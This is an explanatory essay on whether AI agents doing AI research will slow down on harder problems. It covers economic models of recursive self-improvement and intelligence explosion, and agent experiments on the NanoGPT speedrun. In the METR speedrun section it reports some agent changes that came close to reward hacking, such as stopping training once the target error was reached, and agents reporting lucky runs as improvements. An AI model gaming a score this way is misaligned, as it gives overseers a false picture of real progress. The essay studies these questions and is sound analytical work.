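# Will AI-driven research slow down when it reaches harder, riskier problems?

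## What does the argument say, and what must be true for it to hold?

AI research is the work of making AI systems more capable, or cheaper to build and run. People did all of it for most of the field's history, but the leading AI companies now use their own models to help develop the next ones. These are mostly AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agents' total working time overtook people's during the summer of 2026. By mid-August, the research staff ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

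Many researchers expect a feedback loop in which better AI does more or better AI research, which produces better AI again. According to a rival argument, agents are using up the improvements that are easy to find, and progress will slow down as they turn to open-ended research, in which the researcher must choose the question, the method and the standard of success. Agents would fail at this research often and at great expense.

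### From an idea to a training run

An AI model learns in a training run, in which a computing cluster adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. For a large model this can take months. Most improvements start as an idea for changing part of this process, such as the network's design, the data, or the rule for adjusting the numbers. A researcher chooses an idea, codes it, and tests it on a small model, which may take only minutes to train. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so researchers test promising ideas again on larger models. The ideas that pass these tests go into the large training run that produces the company's next model.

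Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's numbers during training, took this route. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, trace it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. Developers have since used it to train models with hundreds of billions of these numbers, and in one case a trillion.

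Researchers often have to repeat earlier steps. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI. They said that a bug or an odd result sends them back to form a new hypothesis and design another experiment. Choosing what to work on took them little time but largely determined how valuable the rest of a project was. Engineering and debugging took up much of the working day.

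Agents have taken on the time-consuming part of research first. OpenAI classified its researchers' use of agents using a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Writing code was the largest use in January 2026 and grew through August, while technical help and the monitoring of training runs also rose notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what agents produced. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

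In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported newer OpenAI figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The figures show that AI helps much more with some tasks than others. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

This unevenness matters because a model improves only when the idea, the test, the code and the final training run all work. OpenAI warns that a failure at any point can hold up the whole loop, so it expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code written and experiments run.

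### The four premises

The argument for a slowdown rests on four claims:

1. Easy improvements run out.
2. AI agents fail often on open-ended research.
3. Those failures are expensive.
4. Nothing offsets them, such as better models or cheaper tests.

"Easy" in the first premise means easy for an agent. Low-hanging improvements are those that today's agents can find without human help, so the supply grows whenever a more capable model arrives and shrinks faster when research speeds up. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and test ideas. At double the pace, the hard problems arrive sooner but the human staff grows no faster than before,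 so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new speed. Cotra roughly estimates that AI had to speed up researchers' labor four to nine times to double the pace of progress at first, and perhaps ten times after several months of faster work. So the first premise is largely common ground. People who expect acceleration accept that ideas get harder to find, but they think AI will improve quickly enough to find them anyway.

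The second premise is about the failure rate, the share of attempts that don't produce a usable result. Agents do best on fixed-score problems, where success is measured by one number, such as the time needed to train a model. Open-ended research has no such number. But a high failure rate doesn't by itself mean research will slow down, since most ideas that human researchers try also fail. An agent that fails nine times in ten still speeds up research if each attempt takes little time and compute and someone can quickly tell which one worked.

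So the argument depends heavily on the third premise. A failed attempt uses compute that another experiment could have used. It may also take up people's time. All four of Owen's interviewees who discussed reliability said that someone has to inspect the work of an unreliable system, and that slow inspection could cancel the benefit of automation. The worst case is a false positive, a result that looks like an improvement but is noise or error. If nobody catches it in the small tests, the company wastes the resources of the large ones on it.

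The fourth premise is the hardest to establish because it rules out many possibilities at once. A new model may succeed where the last one failed, better software may make experiments cheaper, or people may leave routine work to agents and spend their time on problems agents cannot handle. Any of these could keep progress going even if the first three premises were true, so a defender of the argument has to show that even together they would not be enough.

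Few people fully defend all four premises. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, rely mainly on the second and fourth. They expect rapid gains on narrow tasks with checkable results, but not explosive progress, because agents lack judgment in open-ended work and other bottlenecks may remain even if that one is removed. Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, partly support the argument. In their model, each generation of agents gives progress a one-time push and then hits diminishing returns, though a self-sustaining loop remains possible.

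By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI already makes progress at one leading company 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They expect further automation to increase this speedup. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought describes a compounding loop in which each generation of AI designs the next, but he grants in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that limited compute is the strongest objection.

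### Three meanings of "slow down"

These people can misunderstand one another because "slow down" covers three different predictions. Suppose AI progress ran at a pace of 1 before agents helped, and agents have raised it to 2.

Progress might fall back to 1, the pace of people working alone. Agents would then no longer speed up research, but the field would still be ahead of where people alone would have brought it. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, progress follows this pattern within a single generation of agents.

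Or the rate of progress might rise from 2 to 3 when forecasters had expected it to reach 10. Research would then be faster than ever and still speeding up, and would look slow only compared with the forecast. This is closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect for AI progress as a whole. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about systems in which only some parts get faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If agents do 80% of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about 4.8 times faster, and the remaining 20% keeps the speedup below 5 times however fast the agents become.

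The last possibility is that the rate of progress falls below 1, meaning that research moves more slowly than it did before AI helped. This is a much stronger claim, and Amdahl's law doesn't support it, because the formula never gives a figure below 1 when agents speed up some of the work and leave the rest unchanged. A company can also stop giving agents work at which they keep failing. For research to become slower than it was before AI, either the agents' failures would have to do damage that managers overlook or cannot undo, or the remaining problems would have to be so much harder that the old staff could not maintain the old pace, with or without agents. Slower growth in compute could also have this effect, but then the agents' failures would not be the cause.

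Evidence for one of these outcomes is therefore often not evidence for another. Narayanan and Kapoor report a test in which agents tackled the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. That supports the second premise, and so the idea that acceleration has a limit, but it does not show that agents slowed anyone's research. Similarly, an agent that stalls on one well-studied problem is a sign of diminishing returns on that problem. Overall progress may still look smooth because, as Cunningham and Shetty note, companies release new models in quick succession and human discoveries open up new work for agents.

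Missed forecasts are even weaker evidence, because the result depends so much on which forecast one picks. Less than three months before their November update, the most aggressive of Lifland and colleagues' model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup as large as the one they now infer. Progress exceeded that forecast, but it could fall well short of their new one and still be the fastest on record.

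METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main source for the claim that the pace of progress has roughly doubled at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Even so, the assessment is strong evidence against the idea that agents have already slowed Anthropic below its earlier pace. Whether the pace will later fall is a separate question, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the analysis behind that finding because Anthropic redacted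 it.

### Earlier statements of the worry

Most parts of the argument predate the AI agents it is now applied to. Owen's interviews record what people in the field feared in 2024, when AI mostly helped researchers by completing lines of code. The eight participants named five obstacles to automating their work: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. All eight expected automation over the next five years to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. One doubted that automating even the coding would help, because researchers learn where a new idea can go wrong by writing the code for it. Three thought compute might hold automation back, since companies might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models.

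Two participants expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect. One called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. OpenAI's records show that progress in coding has since exceeded the cautious forecasts, but the records still fit fairly well with the group's prediction that agents would do the implementing and people the choosing.

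By the time OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the debate had moved toward what would happen after automation. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, told Transformer that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks on their own, which is no longer true. He also argued that automating the research effort would not by itself produce enormous gains, because experiments also need compute. That objection has held up better. Narayanan had argued that the need for real-world data would also limit the speed of progress. Davidson was less sure that this limit would apply to AI research, where companies produce much of the relevant data themselves.

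In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University convened researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures that participants had in mind, often without realizing that others pictured a different one. In the "explosion," AI takes over a growing share of research and the gains compound. In the "fizzle," automation spreads just as far, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early. The third future follows Amdahl's law, with people still doing the parts that AI cannot. In the fourth, the "expanding pie," progress keeps demanding new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if research moves very fast.

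The workshop participants did not agree on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues also doubted that new data would settle the question in advance, because each side could explain away unwelcome results. Someone who expects a slowdown can treat every newly automated task as one of the easy ones, so that rapid automation only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Failures need not persuade people who expect an explosion either, since they can blame gaps in the available software tools that developers will soon close. The participants proposed watching for several signs, including whether researchers whose tasks AI has taken over keep finding that further progress requires new, hard-to-automate work from them.

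## In theory, does progress slow once AI has made the easy improvements?

Well before AI agents took up research, economists had evidence that easy improvements run out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the progress each one makes. In the industries, products and firms they studied, research effort had risen substantially while its productivity had fallen sharply. One of their examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. By the time of their study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

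Chips kept improving anyway because the industry kept adding researchers. AI is a new source of research effort, and the theoretical question is whether it adds effort faster than it uses up ideas. The answer depends largely on whether AI can do all of a researcher's work or only some of it.

### A race between harder ideas and more researchers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the standard model of the feedback loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all the work of improving AI software and runs on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling takes more research than the one before.

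They illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and so two months. Each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, and four need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress slows toward a halt, even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, the third takes about 1.1, and an infinite number of doublings would take eight months in total. The tipping point is a factor of two, where difficulty grows exactly as fast as the workforce.

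Eth and Davidson express this balance with one number, the returns to research, *r*. It is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort since the field began. They count a gain in capability as a doubling if it helps research as much as doubling efficiency would.

The speed of the loop follows from *r* in three steps:

1. If one doubling of total effort brings *r* doublings of software, then one doubling of software takes 1/*r* doublings of effort. Total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
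2. Since the total grows by that factor every time, the new research needed for each doubling also grows by 2^(1/*r*).
3. Twice as many AI researchers now share the work, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

When *r* is 1, the factor is also 1 and software keeps doubling at a steady rate. When *r* is 1.2, the factor is about 0.89, so progress speeds up. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the second takes 27 and the third 24, and the endless series of doublings takes about nine months in total. If the model held exactly, the software would become infinitely good by then. As the Oxford researcher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, nobody in the field seems to expect that. People who use these models expect them to stop matching reality before then.

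When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, so progress slows. Starting from the same 30 days, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings still produce a roughly 30-fold improvement in ten months. But the fifth takes slightly longer than the roughly three months that Eth and Davidson assign to a doubling at the 2025 pace. Progress in this model can eventually fall below the pace that people had set because the model holds compute fixed and lets the workforce grow only through better software, whereas companies in 2025 were adding both people and chips.

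### How large are the returns to research?

The available estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. For image recognition, Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and got a median estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

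Eth and Davidson first adjusted these figures to a range of about 1 to 4, because efficiency figures leave out much of the gain from new capabilities and from improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers had made the measured gains while their supply of compute was growing. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 0.7 times as long. They gave a 30–60% chance that progress would keep accelerating under the conditions of their model.

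Even that wide range may understate the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill (2025), who helped produce estimates of this kind, argue in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that the evidence behind them is weak. Counting the papers in one field leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on "residual connections" (shortcuts between the layers of a network), which drew heavily on work in computer vision. Data on the results of research are no better, since Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software and had to assume steady progress.

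Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate without counting papers. They combined the growth of OpenAI's staff, about 2.3-fold a year, and of its spending on compute, about 3.7-fold, with a roughly threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96. They add that if experiments need compute as well as researchers, all their estimates should shrink to about a third of their value, which puts them all below 1.

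Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the historical figures. Most software progress might come from better data, and much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. If so, some of the gain that analysts credit to research came from companies buying more chips, and AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could not repeat that part. But Epoch AI also thinks that some analyses used overly conservative estimates, so some corrections could make a slowdown look less likely.

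The standard model therefore lets us state the question precisely but not answer it. It also assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet the case.

### Agents that can reach only some improvements

Cunningham and Shetty built their apple-picking model for agents that already do some research on their own but cannot replace people. Improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an agent can reach only those up to a certain height but picks them more cheaply. The agent's reach, written λ, is the share of all possible improvements that it can find. The share still waiting to be found is:

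improvements left = λ · e^(−*aA* − *hH*) + (1 − λ) · e^(−*hH*)

*A* is the money spent on agents, *H* is the money spent on people, and *a* and *h* are the rates at which each kind of spending yields improvements. The number e is about 2.718, so e^(−*x*) shrinks from 1 toward 0 as *x* grows. The first part of the formula covers the low-hanging improvements, which both agents and people can find. The second part covers the improvements that only people can find, so spending on agents doesn't affect it.

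Suppose λ is 0.6, the agents' rate is 1 and the human rate is 0.1. (These numbers are only an illustration.) At the start, money spent on agents finds improvements at a rate of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and money spent on people at a rate of 0.1, so a company should spend on agents. Their return then drops quickly as they use up what they can reach. People's return drops too, but more slowly, because they can still search the rest of the tree. Money should move back to people when the next unit of spending would find equally much either way, which happens when spending on agents reaches:

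(1/*a*) · ln[λ(*a* − *h*) / ((1 − λ)*h*)]

Here this is ln(0.54 / 0.04) = ln 13.5, or about 2.6 units. By then the agents have reduced the easy improvements from 60% of the original total to about 4%. With the 40% that the agents can't reach, about 44% of all improvements are left. If the company had spent the same 2.6 units on people alone, 77% would be left.

A company that can use both agents and people should compare what the next unit of budget buys from each. By that measure, people become the better choice at this point, even though the agents are still far ahead. People given the same budget would catch up with the agents only much later, at about 9.2 units. That budget is the expenditure horizon, which experimenters can measure by giving both sides the same problem and the same money.

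### What happens after the burst

Once the money moves back to people, progress returns to its pace before the agents arrived and does not fall below it. People again halve the number of remaining improvements with every 6.9 units of spending. Without the agents, they would have needed 8.1 units to get down to 44%, so the field is 5.5 units ahead of where it would have been, and that lead stays constant.

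"Pace" here means the fraction of the remaining improvements found per unit of spending. People find a smaller number of improvements than they did at the start because fewer are left, but that would also have happened without agents.

This floor holds only if the company switches from agents to people in time. If it had already spent 5 units on agents, the next unit spent on them would yield only about a tenth as much as it would if spent on people. Progress would then be slower than the human pace until someone noticed. The model assumes that managers know when returns have dropped, but this is harder to tell in open-ended research than on a problem with a score.

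A stronger model has a longer reach and sets off a new burst. The table adds two more models to the example, each arriving just as the previous burst ends.

| Reach of the new model (λ) | Spending on agents during the burst | Improvements left afterwards | Spending people alone would need for the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 44% | 8.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 22% | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 11% | 6.9 |

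Raising the reach to 0.9 brings as large a proportional gain as raising it to 0.8 did, because each model closes half the gap its predecessor left. A smaller increase brings a much smaller gain. If λ rose only from 0.6 to 0.65, the second burst would end with 39% left.

The field's overall speed then depends on how often new models arrive. When they arrive back to back, as in the last two rows, progress runs at almost three times the human pace. If a new model arrives once every five units of spending, people do the research for about half of that budget, and progress averages 1.9 times the human pace. A field can therefore move about twice as fast as before while better models keep coming, even though each one runs out of improvements. If the models stopped getting better, progress would return to the human pace within one burst.

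Cunningham and Shetty give two different values for a burst. In one place they write that agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of a professional's labor, and in another they put the figure at around a month. Both values come from a loose reading of informal evidence, such as AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that an AI had made between a few days and a bit over a week of progress on one task. Running an agent worth a week of work twice will not deliver two weeks of work, because the first run has already found the improvements the agent can reach.

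### When the bursts sustain themselves

Cunningham and Shetty's first version takes improvements in AI models as given. In their second version, agents work on AI research, and the improvements they find extend the reach of the next generation. Agents then sustain progress without human help if each generation improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it.

If one extra point of reach exposes enough new improvements to give the next model another 1.2 points, the following steps are 1.44 and 1.73 points, and progress accelerates. If it leads to only 0.8 points, the following steps are 0.64 and 0.51, and the total gain never exceeds five points. For progress to accelerate, the density of improvements just beyond the agents' present reach, multiplied by the reach that each improvement adds, must be greater than 1. Cunningham and Shetty also state this condition in terms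 of a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Each doubling of the time horizon must make agents good enough at research to cause more than one doubling in the next generation.

Density can vary along the tree. Agents might do well while many simple improvements lie just above their reach, then come to a stretch where nearly every improvement requires a deep new idea. A loop that sustains itself today could stall there, and a weak loop could speed up after a human discovery. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and do not estimate the density.

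Tom Cunningham and another group of researchers later estimated a more general model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one point is a small step in general ability. They calculate that the self-improvement loop would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents launched.

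By this estimate, the loop is too weak to accelerate on its own, but it has been getting stronger. The estimate is rough, and its authors stress the vast uncertainty in both the data and the model. The 15% threshold applies when companies stop adding people and compute. While budgets are growing, a loop below the threshold can still add to the progress they bring, so falling short of 15% doesn't mean that progress is slowing.

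### What the apple-picking model leaves out

The return to the human pace follows from a few strong assumptions, some of which make agents look less useful than they are. One is that the set of possible improvements is fixed, whereas real discoveries often create more. In the contest to train a small language model quickly, a human competitor borrowed a network design from computer vision in November 2024, which cut the time from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes, and later records kept building on it. If people's discoveries keep creating easy improvements, agents can make them almost at once, and progress between bursts stays faster than it would be with people working alone.

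Eth and Davidson suggest that growing compute may also have replenished the supply of easy improvements, because each new scale of hardware let researchers find ones that nobody had looked for at that scale. If companies stopped building larger clusters, the easy improvements would run out sooner than we would expect from the historical record.

The apple-picking model also leaves out teamwork. Its agents replace people but never help them, although much of the AI use in real research is assistance. Suppose this help doubles the human rate in the example from 0.1 to 0.2. Money then moves back to people sooner, after 1.8 units instead of 2.6, with 50% of improvements left. But the human pace to which progress returns is twice as fast, so people halve the remainder every 3.5 units instead of every 6.9. AI could instead slow people down if checking the agents' work took more time than their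 help saved.

The model also assumes, for simplicity, that people search at random. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that real researchers direct their attention, and they don't know whether this would change the results significantly. People would waste less effort if they left the low-hanging improvements to agents and aimed for the high ones, although few low ones are left by the time the burst ends.

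Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the compute that experiments need, which could slow both agents and people. Of the omissions they list, only this one clearly supports the argument for a slowdown.

Because ideas get harder to find, percentage growth can be lower after a burst of AI progress than before it, even though the field is further ahead. The basic model leaves this out by assuming that people always find the same fraction of what remains. Cunningham and Shetty show how to combine it with the growth model used by Bloom and colleagues, in which a fixed staff produces less and less percentage growth as knowledge accumulates. A burst then has the same effect as extra human research in the past. In the worked example, people resume at the level of difficulty they would otherwise have reached 5.5 units of spending later. The size of the effect depends on how large the burst is relative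 to all earlier research. A burst worth a week or a month would make no noticeable difference compared with the 10,000 person-years that Cunningham and Shetty use as an illustrative figure for AI.

### Partial and full automation

People who expect an explosion can accept nearly all of this and reply that it applies only while agents need people. The formulas support this reply. In the example, a reach of 0.99 moves the switch back to people from 2.6 to 6.8 units and leaves only about 1% of improvements still to be found. As λ approaches 1, the switching point moves toward infinity. Once agents can find everything that people can, at a lower price, there is no reason to switch back, so progress doesn't return to a human pace. Agents can then go on to any improvements that no person could find. From then on the standard model applies, and whether progress speeds up depends on *r*.

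The final stage before full automation could also go faster than the apple-picking model suggests. Eth and Davidson point out that once AI does 95% of research tasks, people can concentrate on the other 5%, giving those tasks about 20 times as much human effort as before. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to the same factor. In practice the gain would be smaller, because with 20 times as many people on a task, some of their work would overlap.

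If this reply is right, a plateau in today's agents is weak evidence about AI that can do the whole job. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the model, growth became explosive and mathematically infinite within six years. Advances in one field of research helped the others, and higher economic output paid for more research. Together, these two feedback loops overcame the falling returns to ideas. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as further tasks were automated quickly enough.

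However, the reply assumes full automation without showing that agents will achieve it. Until they do, the field depends on some mixture of bursts and human research, and the improvements that agents still can't find may include the ones they need to automate more of the research.

Fully automating research might not prevent a slowdown either. In models by Cunningham and colleagues, AI that does all the research can still run into diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input, which weakens the feedback loop of AI improving AI. They disagree with the certainty of the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

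Ord adds the objection that the standard model treats improvement as continuous, while AI researchers benefit from most discoveries only when a new model is ready. If each round of the loop always takes, say, two months, there can be only six rounds a year, and progress cannot become infinite in finite time however large each improvement is. Progress can still grow faster than exponentially, but for runaway growth the time per round has to shrink rapidly toward zero. Eth and Davidson had considered a similar problem and thought developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Ord expects such a period to end once developers cannot shorten the loop any further.

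Both sides of this dispute mostly model AI researchers becoming more numerous rather than smarter, because efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter and would presumably do so where that helped more. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower the estimates. Smarter researchers might contribute far more than additional ones, which would raise *r*. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so using it to measure progress would lower *r*.

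## Do AI agents run out of improvements on well-studied problems?

The apple-picking model predicts that an agent working alone on one problem will make quick gains and then stall, while people keep making progress. Researchers can test this on long-studied problems with a fixed scoring method, because past work shows roughly how much effort each further gain takes.

The problem they have used most is the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon. Contestants train a language model with 124 million adjustable numbers on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's error in predicting unseen text falls to a set level. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

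### Deep and shallow ideas

METR (2026) sorted the 77 records by how non-obvious each idea was. It rated Muon, which cut training time by 21%, as a breakthrough. Deep ideas also appeared late in the contest. In January 2026 a contributor invented "paired head attention," a new design for the part of the network that relates words to one another, and gained about 3%.

But shallow and moderate changes, such as switching to a faster software library, produced a speedup of about 21-fold out of the 31-fold total. Since speedups multiply, the deeper ideas added a factor of only about 1.5. Easy improvements can add up to a lot, although many of the early ones only brought old code up to date with published research.

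The contest credits four records from late 2025 and early 2026 to an AI system together with a person. For two of them, Cunningham and Shetty report gains of about 1.2%, from one system replacing slow loops with faster library calls, and about 0.9%, from another merging two operations on the chip. A third system, Station, found that one of the settings had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months.

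METR rated none of the four agent records as deep. Most recent human records look similar, and four cases are too few to reveal a difference, so the ratings don't show that agents are limited to shallower improvements than humans. We also can't use the record list to determine when an agent's returns start to fall, because it leaves out failed attempts and the amount of compute the agents used.

### Seven hundred changes in two days

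Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, ran an experiment in March 2026 that did count the failures. His system, autoresearch, gave an agent a short training program and one chip. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), the same 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. About 97% of the attempts failed, but each took only about five minutes of training, and the agent found improvements that Karpathy had missed when tuning the program by hand.

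Most of the successful changes adjusted constants. Some only changed the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes a training run's starting point. Karpathy called the adjustments real but not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research. Critics said the agent did little more than AutoML, older software that automatically searches for good settings and network designs. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker than an agent that can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments.

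Agents left room for improvement on the autoresearch task in the spring. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the company's automated system later beat the best known result, reaching the same quality 1.3 times as fast.

### What the same money buys from people and agents

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to measure agents' expenditure horizons, the budgets at which people catch up with them. To do this, METR needed to know how much people's progress on the speedrun had cost, which nobody had recorded.

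Two contributors who had set 25 records between them estimated how long they had spent on six of them. They had spent about 142 hours for a combined gain of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. The inventor of paired head attention tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only paired head attention worked. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised the model's estimates to match what the contributors remembered. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR rounded the cost to $2,500.

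That price stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR found this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range. Still, over this stretch of a heavily studied problem, improvements did not become noticeably harder for people to find.

The agents did worse as their budgets grew. METR ran six agents, each with a different model, starting from the 78th record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 and use 32 H100 chips for five days. METR then checked each reported improvement by re-running the solution more than 40 times. The gains from two older models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared because those agents had mistaken lucky runs for improvements. Their expenditure horizon was therefore essentially zero.

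The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 and ended with training about 1% faster, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300 and ended about 1.5% faster. These figures imply that returns had nearly stopped by then. People would gain about 1.3% for $3,300, so Opus 4.8 had gained about that much at its horizon and added only about 0.2 percentage points afterward. If it spent its full budget, those 0.2 points took another $6,700, for which people could have gained about 2.7 points.

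Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its own setup, which let the agents run many experiments at once and probably encouraged waste. A more efficient setup would make the gains cheaper, but METR thinks it probably wouldn't make them larger. The cost figure for human work excludes compute, but this matters little because the two contributors each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on compute across all their records.

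The horizons are uncertain because they depend heavily on the price of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if each 1% gain cost people only $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The 1–1.5% total gain is more reliable because it does not depend on that price.

Even that gain was only partly useful. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best agents' ideas were good enough to accept, and these accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 had found by studying the timings in its own logs. But the agents were "mostly fiddling with knobs," and such changes are less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, mostly new combinations of the same few settings.

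A few changes came close to reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure. One stopped training as soon as the error reached the target.

METR concludes that agents working alone had little effect on progress in the speedrun up to that point. It did not test people and agents working together, which might do much better than either alone.

### How quickly newer models reach further

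Agents can go further when people keep supplying ideas. In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect tried another track of the speedrun, one that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's numbers. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did about 10,000 training runs and could read the contestants' public submissions. The best agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

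The agents reached that result largely by combining and tuning methods that people had posted. Those human discoveries had made more improvements possible for them. When Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, the agents could not improve on the starting point at all.

In its August study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access. It made 153 runs with 18 models, using eight Nvidia H200 chips for each run. The agents started from a well-tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, and they knew that a better method existed. The best human submission had a claimed count of 2,600 steps. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after about a day, so the final results come from runs of very different lengths. The table also shows how much of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps the same runs had closed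 after 24 hours, calculated from the step counts in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 (best run) | 24% | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
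| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Even Fable 5 had diminishing returns. It saved 280 steps on the first day and took almost eight more days to save another 284. But it kept improving past the level where weaker models had stopped.

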